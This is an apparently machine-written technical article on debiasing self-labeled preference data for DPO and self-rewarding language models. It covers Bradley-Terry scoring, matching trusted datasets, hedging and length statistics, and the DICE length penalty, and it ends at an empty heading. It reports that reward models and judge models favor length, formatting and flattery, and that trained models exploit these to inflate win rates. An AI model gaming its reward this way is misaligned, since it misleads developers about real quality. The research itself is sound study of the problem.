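# Debiasing self-labeled preference data by matching a trusted dataset

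## How does a nuisance feature get into preference data that a model labels itself?

In the last stage of training, a language model learns to give the kind of answer people prefer, using comparisons between answers. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so some methods let the model compare its own answers, and any bias in its judgments passes into the training data. If the model favors long answers or heavy use of bullet points, its next version produces more of them. One remedy is to match the self-labeled data to a trusted dataset, which is a smaller set of comparisons usually labeled by people. A developer measures the length or formatting patterns in the trusted set, then alters the self-labeled data until its measurements match.

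### Preference pairs and the models trained on them

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The label records an order and nothing else. To get from many such orders to a score, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

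$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance.

A reward model is a neural network that outputs this score. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss doesn't depend on why the labeler chose a response. If chosen responses tend to be longer, a score that rises with length will lower the loss, even if length didn't affect the labeler's decision.

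The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model first and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model (usually the model as it stood before this stage). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best solution to the penalized problem has a known form, and solving it for the score gives

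$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under the reference model. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and very expensive to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts the implicit reward into the reward model's loss and trains the language model on the pairs directly:

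$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still misranks.

### One round of self-labeling

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made self-labeling well known with the procedure in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round that followed, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training sampled four responses to each prompt and graded each response from 0 to 5 three times, and the average was its score. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, while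 prompts with tied scores were dropped. DPO on the 3,964 pairs from the first round produced the next model, which generated and graded 6,942 pairs for the second.

The labeler is the model itself, prompted as a judge, and its judgments depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When Yuan and colleagues tested two grading prompts on the same early model, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with one prompt and 26.6% with the other. Under their preferred rubric, an answer earns its fourth point for answering "directly and comprehensively" and its fifth for containing no extraneous material. The first criterion favors longer answers and the second favors shorter ones, but the first is probably easier to satisfy, because the model can simply write more.

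A developer can use the prompt to tell the judge to ignore a nuisance feature. The judge prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) contains the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." *SERL* (2025), a later self-judging method, puts the safeguard outside the prompt. It counts a comparison only if the two responses are of similar length, and gives a larger reward to a winner that is also the shorter one.

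The other common labeler is the implicit reward. After one round of DPO on human-labeled pairs, a model can score any response without a grading prompt. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this score to rank a model's own samples. Length affects the score because of how it is computed. A reward model computes its score at the final token (a token is a word or part of a word), whereas the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token in the response, as Puri and Prakash (2026) note in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. When the response comes from the current model, the expected log-ratio at each position is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to rise with length, whatever the extra text contains.

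### Where the lean starts

Both labelers derive from human judgments, which already tend to favor longer responses. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set drawn from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of pairs. Part of this preference is surely legitimate, since a longer answer often contains more of what the user needed.

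Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the legitimate part from the rest. In 2,500 pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models, they found that when only one of the two responses had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They then had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing the content as little as possible. On these rewrites, the features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while a model trained on people's labels rewarded them. The human correlation comes from only 100 pairs per feature, so its size is uncertain, but the gap between the two correlations is harder to attribute to chance.

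### Why a small lean grows

Developers can get a clearer contrast in quality by drawing more samples per prompt and pairing the best with the worst, but this also amplifies the effect of any bias the labeler has. Suppose that the scores and lengths of a model's responses to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.2. If the labeler ranks two samples, the chosen response will be longer than the rejected one by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The expected gap rises to 0.41 with four samples and 0.71 with sixteen.

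DPO then trains on thousands of such pairs. The reasons one answer is better than another vary by prompt, but the preferred answer is longer on average across the dataset, so the model easily learns to write longer responses. The labeler again picks the longer of these new responses, and the following round starts from a higher average length. Because the labeler only ranks the current samples against each other, nothing in the loop returns the average length to its original level.

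The original experiment showed this pattern. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the model's average answer length was 1,092 before any self-labeled training, 1,552 after one round (up 42%) and 2,552 after two (up another 64%). Over the same rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. Yuan and colleagues noted that length may have contributed to these gains. They also compared answers by hand on 50 instructions and found the later models better, so length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, although human graders also tend to prefer long answers.

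Newer models show a milder version of the effect, even when the score comes from a separate reward model. In *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words after training against an uncorrected reward model, while an independent grader's quality score rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

Self-labeling adds a second route, because training changes the model as a labeler as well as a writer. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) isolated this route in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They corrupted some of the labels that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had given itself on a safety task, trained it on them for one round, and then continued from that point with either the model itself or a frozen judge doing the labeling. When the initial labels agreed with a stronger outside model 72.1% of the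 time, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points by the third round with self-judging and 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When the labels agreed only 17.0% of the time, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. The corrupted labels were flipped at random and didn't favor any feature, so these figures don't show how fast a preference for length, for example, would grow. But they make it plausible that a bias in the first round's labels will alter the judge that produces the second round's.

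### Length, formatting and hedging

A nuisance feature is a measurable property of a response that influences the label more than its effect on quality justifies. Three serve as examples throughout.

Length is the simplest nuisance feature to measure. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, count characters, and Bharadwaj and colleagues count tokens. The length gap of a pair is the chosen response's length minus the rejected response's length. Two useful summaries of a dataset are the average gap and the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. They can disagree if a few very long responses dominate the average.

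To measure formatting, Bharadwaj and colleagues record whether a list is present. Shinoda and colleagues count the double asterisks that produce bold text, paragraph breaks, and exclamation marks.

Measuring hedging, or wording that signals uncertainty, requires a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that includes "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and all forms of "seem" and "appear", with a separate list of boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely", that signal confidence. The matching rules accept only whole words and skip a word if there is a negation in the three tokens before it. To put counts of different features on one scale, Liu and colleagues take the chosen-minus-rejected difference for each feature, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation.

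The same feature can be favored in one dataset and disfavored in another. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one open reward model gave plain answer openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The difference was small in the human-labeled data used to train that model, where hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite preference in a dataset of questions about images, with responses rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs whose lengths differ by at most 15%, the preferred responses contain 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

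Even length bias can favor shorter answers instead of longer ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested, but some models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity scored concise wrong answers above correct ones. A correction that assumes a preference for longer answers can therefore make the bias worse.

### Length-controlled win rate

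Most results on length bias are reported as a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) designed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* to fix the benchmark. The raw win rate is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the tested model's answer beats a baseline model's answer. It depends strongly on answer length. When they asked a version of GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%.

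The length-controlled version answers a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if both models' answers had the same length? It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts,

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{len})}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

in which the $\theta$ terms stand for the two models' general strength, the middle term for the length difference and the last term for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions gives the controlled rate. For the same GPT-4 Turbo model the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The agreement of the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, a large ranking based on human votes, rose from a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98.

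Asking Claude 2.1 for detail instead of brevity raised its raw win rate from 9.2% to 24.4%, more than the entire gain from two rounds of self-labeled training in the early self-rewarding result. Raw and length-controlled win rates can also move in opposite directions. Shinoda and colleagues used a small reward model to label training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with its plain scores and once with a length penalty subtracted. The penalty lowered the raw win rate from 47.47% to 40.18% and raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.53% to 44.49%.

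The control covers only length. Dubois and colleagues note that it leaves other biases in place, including the judge's preference for lists and for its own outputs. The control can also be manipulated. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters gave a raw rate of 3.7%, but a controlled rate of 25.9% in an early version and 12.2% after a fix.

The same difficulty arises, with more at stake, when a developer corrects the training data instead of the benchmark. Suppose the self-labeled pairs show a large average length gap, the trusted dataset shows almost none, and the developer adjusts the self-labeled pairs until the two averages agree. A labeler with no length bias could have produced the new average, but so could one that still picks the longer answer on half of the prompts and the shorter one on the other half, or one that now bases its choices on bullet points instead of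 length. Matching the feature's statistics to those of trusted data therefore doesn't show that the labeler's bias is gone.

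## What does it mean to match a trusted dataset, and is that dataset the right target?

Before changing any labels, a developer has to decide which statistic should match across the two datasets and what value it should take. Neither decision is obvious, even for length, because some statistics reveal much more about a labeler than others, and the trusted value may reflect the biases of whoever labeled the trusted dataset.

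### Which statistic to match

The weakest target is an equal mean length gap. If chosen responses in the trusted dataset are 15 tokens longer than rejected ones on average, the developer adjusts the self-labeled data until its average is also 15. But a few large gaps can offset many small ones in the opposite direction. If the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in nine pairs and 180 tokens shorter in a tenth, the mean gap is zero even though the longer response was chosen in nine of the ten pairs.

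Matching how often the longer response wins avoids this problem, because every pair counts once. But this measure doesn't account for the size of the length gap, so a win by 3 tokens counts as much as a win by 300.

Matching the whole distribution of the gap is stricter than matching its win rate or mean. The developer sorts the gaps into bins of, say, 10 tokens and makes each bin's share the same in both datasets. The win rate and the mean then match too, apart from small differences within bins. The shape of the distribution matters because length bias isn't equally strong at all lengths. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to a reward model's scores, it rose steadily for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest.

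All three statistics mix the labeler's behavior with properties of the prompts and responses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $\ell$ is the label. Only the last factor belongs to the labeler. Sampling the two responses already fixes the size of the gap, and the labeler decides only its sign. A stronger target therefore compares the labelers on similar material:

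$$\rho(k, d) = P(\text{longer response wins} \mid \text{prompt type } k,\ \text{gap size } d)$$

The developer requires the longer answer to be chosen at the same rate in both datasets for every prompt type and, if there is enough data, for every size of length gap. Suppose the trusted dataset has equal numbers of requests for an explanation and factual questions, and people choose the longer answer for 80% of the former and 40% of the latter. Its overall rate is 60%. A self-labeled dataset with a rate of 60% on both kinds of prompt has the same overall rate, but that rate is 20 points too low for explanations and 20 points too high for factual questions.

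A stricter target is noisier because it relies on rates estimated from fewer pairs. A 60% rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when estimated from 1,000 trusted pairs, but about 7 points when estimated from a group of 50. A developer who matches the group's rate exactly is therefore partly matching sampling noise.

### The trusted value or zero

Many corrections for length force the gap to zero, so that the longer response wins half the time, instead of matching a trusted value. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) describes a common method, length balancing. If pairs in which the chosen response is 20 tokens longer outnumber pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter, the developer discards the surplus at random, and repeats this for every bin of length differences.

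In the three datasets used for that experiment, the longer response won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time before balancing. Balancing lowered the reward models' accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, from 70% to 61.9% and from 80% to 73.1%. Part of each drop comes from losing a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues point out that ranking by length alone is correct whenever the chosen response is longer, so a biased model gains accuracy where such pairs are the majority. Losing the shortcut can't explain everything, though. On WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, the balanced model did worse than always picking the longer answer and barely better than chance.

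A target of zero is right if length doesn't affect quality, and the trusted value is right if the trusted labelers gave length its proper weight. *One Bias After Another* proposes a target that needs neither assumption, which is that length should make no difference to the score once correctness is held fixed. The experiment used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. This target requires answers that someone can check, which most prompts in preference data don't have.

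### One matched rate, four sets of labels

Matching the trusted dataset's rate does not show that the labels are accurate, even when that rate is the right target. Suppose a model has labeled 1,000 pairs, and the longer response is truly better in 600 of them. The labeler picks the longer response in all 600, and also in 200 of the other 400. The longer response wins 80% of the time, and 20% of the labels are wrong. In the trusted dataset, the longer response wins 60% of the time, which is also the true rate in this example. The developer can bring the labeler's rate down to 60% in several ways.

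| Change to the data | Longer response wins | Share of weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Reweight the pairs, or drop some at random | 60% | 15% |
| Flip the 200 wrong labels | 60% | 0% |
| Flip 200 "longer wins" labels at random | 60% | 30% |

To reweight, the developer counts each of the 800 "longer wins" pairs as 0.75 of a pair and each of the 200 "shorter wins" pairs as 2, which gives totals of 600 and 400. All 200 wrong labels are among the "longer wins" pairs, and they still account for 150 of the total weight of 1,000, or 15%. Dropping 500 of the "longer wins" pairs at random has the same effect, since it leaves 500 pairs in total, about 75 of them with wrong labels.

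Reweighting also changes the correct rate. The longer response was truly better in 60% of the original pairs, but those pairs now carry only 45% of the weight, so the trusted rate of 60% no longer applies. Labels reweighted to match it still overstate how often the longer response is better by 15 points, compared with 20 before.

Flipping labels doesn't change the pairs, so the longer response should still win in 60% of them. But matching that rate shows only that errors favoring the longer response are as common as errors favoring the shorter one. If the developer flips 200 "longer wins" labels at random, about 50 of the flips correct a mistake and 150 create one. That leaves about 150 errors in each direction, so the overall lean toward length is gone, but the total number of errors has risen from 200 to about 300. A labeler that got 800 of the 1,000 pairs wrong, 400 in each direction,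 would also match the 60% rate.

Every corrected row of the table has the same matched statistic. Choosing the right 200 labels to flip requires information about individual pairs, which the trusted rate doesn't provide.

### When the longer answer is the better one

The example assumed that the trusted rate was the true one. In practice, the trusted rate reflects people's choices, which may themselves be biased toward length.

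In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much experts' preferences depend on length. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, using a system prompt that asked for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness and so on. In 1,530 comparisons, practicing lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of cases, so the comparisons couldn't show whether the lawyers were responding to quality or to length.

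Yang and colleagues then reversed the length difference in a second experiment with twelve of the lawyers. They took 300 pairs that the lawyers had already judged, kept the "excellent" answer in each, and replaced the weaker answer with a longer one from the same model. The new answer was written to be longer than the excellent one by as many words as the old one had been shorter, so if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the old weaker one 600, the new one had about 1,400. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

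To estimate the share due to length, Yang and colleagues assumed that the reversal changed only the direction of length's contribution, $L$, and left the contribution of everything else, $Q$, as it was:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 points for everything else, so length accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over a coin toss. With only twelve lawyers, the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

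Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate length bias from substance. The longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and writing to a word count may have changed their quality in other ways. The longer answer should have won about 57% of the original 300 comparisons if the whole length effect is bias, and the observed 70% if it is all substance. A developer who wanted to use these lawyers as trusted labelers couldn't tell from their labels alone which figure to match.

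The original comparisons also bear on which statistic to use. When Yang and colleagues sorted them by the size of the length difference, the higher-level answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, with no clear trend. The lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. If so, a win rate describes their preference better than a mean gap does.

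Whether length helps also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) distinguish length-sensitive requests, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", which call for a detailed answer, from length-neutral ones, such as the narrow factual question of what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model computes separate scores for quality and length, and a third component uses the prompt to set how much the length score counts.

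They compared this adaptive model with a standard one and with one trained on length-balanced data. On WebGPT, the standard model misranked 64.2% of length-neutral pairs and 19.5% of length-sensitive pairs. Balancing changed these error rates to 37.2% and 44.3%, and overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. The adaptive model's error rates were 46.6% and 30.5%, and its overall accuracy was 63.2%.

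These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that there are two kinds of question. Bu and colleagues counted a pair as length-neutral if the chosen response was the shorter one and as length-sensitive otherwise, regardless of the prompt. Any model that relies less on length will tend to improve on pairs where the shorter response won and get worse on the rest, even if the prompts are all of one kind. The classification also can't be applied to a new prompt, because it depends on knowing which response was chosen.

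Bu and colleagues' analysis of Reddit data is more useful here because a forum is known before anyone rates an answer. They measured the correlation between people's ratings and answer length in forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation differed by forum, and the adaptive model followed those differences in its own reliance on length more closely than a model designed to ignore length did. A developer could use a category like the forum to match rates by prompt type.

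Bu and colleagues also trained language models against each reward model. Answers averaged 198 tokens before this training, 261 after training with the standard reward model, 125 with the balanced one and 228 with the adaptive one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced version to the standard version in 25% of comparisons and the standard version in 45%. It preferred the adaptive version to the standard version in 37% and the standard version in 28%. Some of the balanced version's losses may come from GPT-4o's own preference for longer answers, since the standard version's answers were more than twice as long. But the balanced version's answers were also much shorter than before training, which suggests that forcing the gap to zero taught the model to be brief even where people wanted detail.

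### Biases in the trusted labels

Expertise doesn't guarantee that labelers attend to what matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Surface features explained slightly more of the variation in the clinicians' choices than their own safety ratings did. These features included rated clarity and completeness as well as length, so "surface" is a somewhat harsh label, since a complete medical answer is often a better one. But the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, near the bottom of the preference ranking, failed 6.8%. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

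Hedging is a clearer example of how a trusted dataset can pass on a bias. In the four preference datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined, most of them labeled by people, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with phrases such as "I'm certain", so the bias is against expressed uncertainty rather than in favor of expressed confidence.

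This dislike is partly justified. The same paper tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions and found that 53% of confidently worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of hedged ones. An annotator who prefers the plain answer will therefore often prefer the correct one. But because hedged answers are wrong more often, hedges also help readers decide which answers to check. In a trivia game where players chose between trusting an AI's answer and looking it up, they trusted about 90% of plain or confident answers and looked up about 90% of hedged ones. When the hedges appeared only on wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Users lose this signal when a model learns to avoid hedging.

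*One Bias After Another* sets out how a reward model that can do a task should rank plain and hedged answers:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models in its tests broke this order by ranking an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged one. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also dropped by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge.

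No single hedging rate is right for every dataset, because labelers should prefer the plain response when both are correct and the hedged one when both are wrong. Even perfect labelers would choose few hedged answers in a dataset of easy questions. A developer who matched that rate on hard questions, where the model is often wrong, would train it to be overconfident.

Real datasets also differ in whether their labels favor hedging. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into separate, nameable features, to find what distinguished the responses in seven preference datasets. They then estimated how each feature related to the labels, holding the difference in length constant. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified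 answer raised the win rate by 8 points. In PRISM, whose annotators were encouraged to raise contested topics such as abortion and religion, asserting a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral lowered it by 8 points. In Community Alignment, presenting an answer as dependent on the person's circumstances made no significant difference.

These features aren't identical, and the estimates are correlations, so they don't prove that hedging itself influenced anyone's choice. But a developer who matches HH-RLHF will probably suppress hedging, and one who matches PRISM may encourage it, at least on contested topics. Labels from a model can also favor hedged responses, as GPT-4V's did in the image dataset from *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*.

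### UltraFeedback and the problem of comparable pairs

It therefore matters who labeled the trusted dataset, and the labeler is sometimes another language model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that an audit's estimate of how much a reward relies on a feature also depends on who labeled the data.

UltraFeedback is a common choice of trusted dataset, but its labels come from GPT-4. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

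Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with their majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement would be 33%. By this measure, GPT-4 is about as good as one more human annotator.

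But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern. Human disagreements may largely cancel out across many annotators, while one model's biases recur throughout the dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges preferred the more flattering response in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Matching self-labeled data to UltraFeedback may well improve a weaker model's labels, but it replaces that model's preferences with GPT-4's, which people may not share.

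UltraFeedback's pairs also differ from self-labeled ones in which models wrote the responses. A pair may compare an answer from GPT-4 with one from Pythia-12B, a much weaker model, and a longer answer may win because the stronger model wrote it. Cui and colleagues tried to limit this effect by including both strong and weak models from the same families, so that one style would appear at several levels of quality. In self-labeled data, the same model writes both responses, so a difference in length may reflect little more than random sampling.

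Other datasets differ in similar ways. The average response has 305 tokens in UltraFeedback and 95 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that length alone predicts the label better in a dataset of Reddit answers than in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and attributes the difference to the datasets' contents.

A rate measured on one dataset is a suitable target for another only if their pairs are comparable. Suppose that trusted annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time when the difference in length is large and 52% of the time when it is small. If half of the trusted pairs have large differences, the overall rate is 61%. If only a tenth of the self-labeled pairs have large differences, a labeler with the same judgment as the annotators would choose the longer response 53.8% of the time. A developer who raised that rate to 61% would add a length bias to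 labels that had none.

Matching within groups of similar prompts and gap sizes reduces this risk if the groups capture the differences that matter. A more direct solution is to have the trusted annotators label a random sample of the model's own pairs. The target rate then comes from the same kind of pairs the developer wants to correct, although it still includes any annotator biases.

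## Can a penalty on the model's own scores produce matched pairs?

If a model's scores favor long responses, the simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount per character before ranking the responses. This penalty is a form of what researchers call shaping. It changes which responses are chosen and rejected, but not the training method. The clearest example is DICE, which Chen and colleagues built around the implicit reward. In its main experiment, a single penalty removed almost all of the average length gap, but the trained model's answers probably still grew longer.

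### How DICE chooses the penalty

DICE starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO on trusted pairs. Chen and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3-8B, both trained on UltraFeedback. In each new round, the current model writes 16 responses to every prompt. Each response's score is its implicit reward minus $\alpha$ points for every character of its length $|y|$:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y;\alpha) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

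Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from one round earlier. The response with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. Each value of $\alpha$ therefore produces its own dataset, $\mathcal{D}(\alpha)$, and DICE keeps the one whose mean length gap is closest to zero:

$$\alpha^\star = \arg\min_\alpha \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\alpha)}\big[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,\big]\Big|$$

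The search takes little compute because the scores and lengths stay fixed and each new $\alpha$ only requires ranking the same responses again. The mean gap jumps whenever a different response moves into first or last place, which rules out gradient methods. Chen and colleagues describe the search as random in the main text and as Bayesian optimization in an appendix, but almost any method would work because $\alpha$ is a single number.

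The penalty can change which responses are paired as well as how they are labeled. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and a new $\alpha$ can select a different one. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the responses stayed fixed and only their labels or weights changed.

DICE then replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of the self-labeled pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from UltraFeedback. It trains the model with ordinary DPO for 300 steps and begins the next round with a new search for $\alpha$.

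Without a penalty, the chosen responses in Zephyr's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With $\alpha = 0.023$, they were on average 21 characters shorter. At that penalty, a response 1,000 characters longer than another needs a raw score 23 points higher to tie.

### Why the target is zero

Chen and colleagues justify the correction with a histogram of UltraFeedback's length gaps, which is nearly symmetrical around zero. But the formula for $\alpha^\star$ doesn't use any statistic from a trusted dataset. To match a trusted dataset's mean length gap $m$, a developer would have to minimize $|\mathbb{E}[|y_w| - |y_l|] - m|$ instead.

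A nonzero target $m$ is harder to choose than a target of zero because it has to be adjusted for the number of responses the labeler chooses from. The mean gap grows with that number, roughly tripling between two and 16. If the trusted annotators compared random pairs, a labeler that chose from 16 responses and gave length the same weight as they did would produce a mean gap about three times theirs.

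UltraFeedback's balanced histogram also didn't give Zephyr a balanced implicit reward. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They used DPO to train 2.8-billion-parameter models on two human-labeled datasets in which chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. The trained models still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

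The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers that the trained models wrote. DICE applies the implicit reward to the model's own answers, so a length bias that does not show up in the trusted pairs can strongly affect the self-labeled ones.

### What the penalty changed in the trained model

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for one round with no penalty, the chosen penalty and twice that penalty. They trained with each setting on self-labeled pairs alone and on an even mixture of self-labeled and UltraFeedback pairs. Before this training, Zephyr had a length-controlled win rate of 12.69% and a raw win rate of 10.71% on AlpacaEval.

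| UltraFeedback share | Penalty $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
| Half | 0.046 | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

Without the penalty or the UltraFeedback pairs, the raw win rate rose by almost five points while the length-controlled rate barely changed, so most of the apparent gain came from longer answers. The chosen penalty added 5.6 points to the length-controlled rate. Doubling the penalty overcorrected, cutting the average answer to 876 characters and losing most of that gain.

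The length-controlled rate still depends partly on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length given to a Llama-3-8B model, and the model's length-controlled rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect length rather than quality.

In the first round, the UltraFeedback pairs added 2.6 points without a penalty but only 0.15 points with the chosen penalty. With the penalty, they helped mainly in the second round, when the half-and-half version reached 20.71%. The version without them never improved on its first-round result of 18.88%. For Llama-3, the best share of UltraFeedback pairs was only a tenth, which beat using none by 0.6 points. A second round on UltraFeedback alone cut Zephyr's length-controlled rate to below 5%, so these pairs couldn't replace the self-labeled ones.

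The mean gap also predicted answer length poorly in the mixtures. With no penalty, adding UltraFeedback pairs should have roughly halved the mean gap, but the trained model's answers were slightly longer. With the chosen penalty, adding them shortened the answers by 261 characters, even though the mean gap was near zero with or without them.

### Whether answers still grew longer

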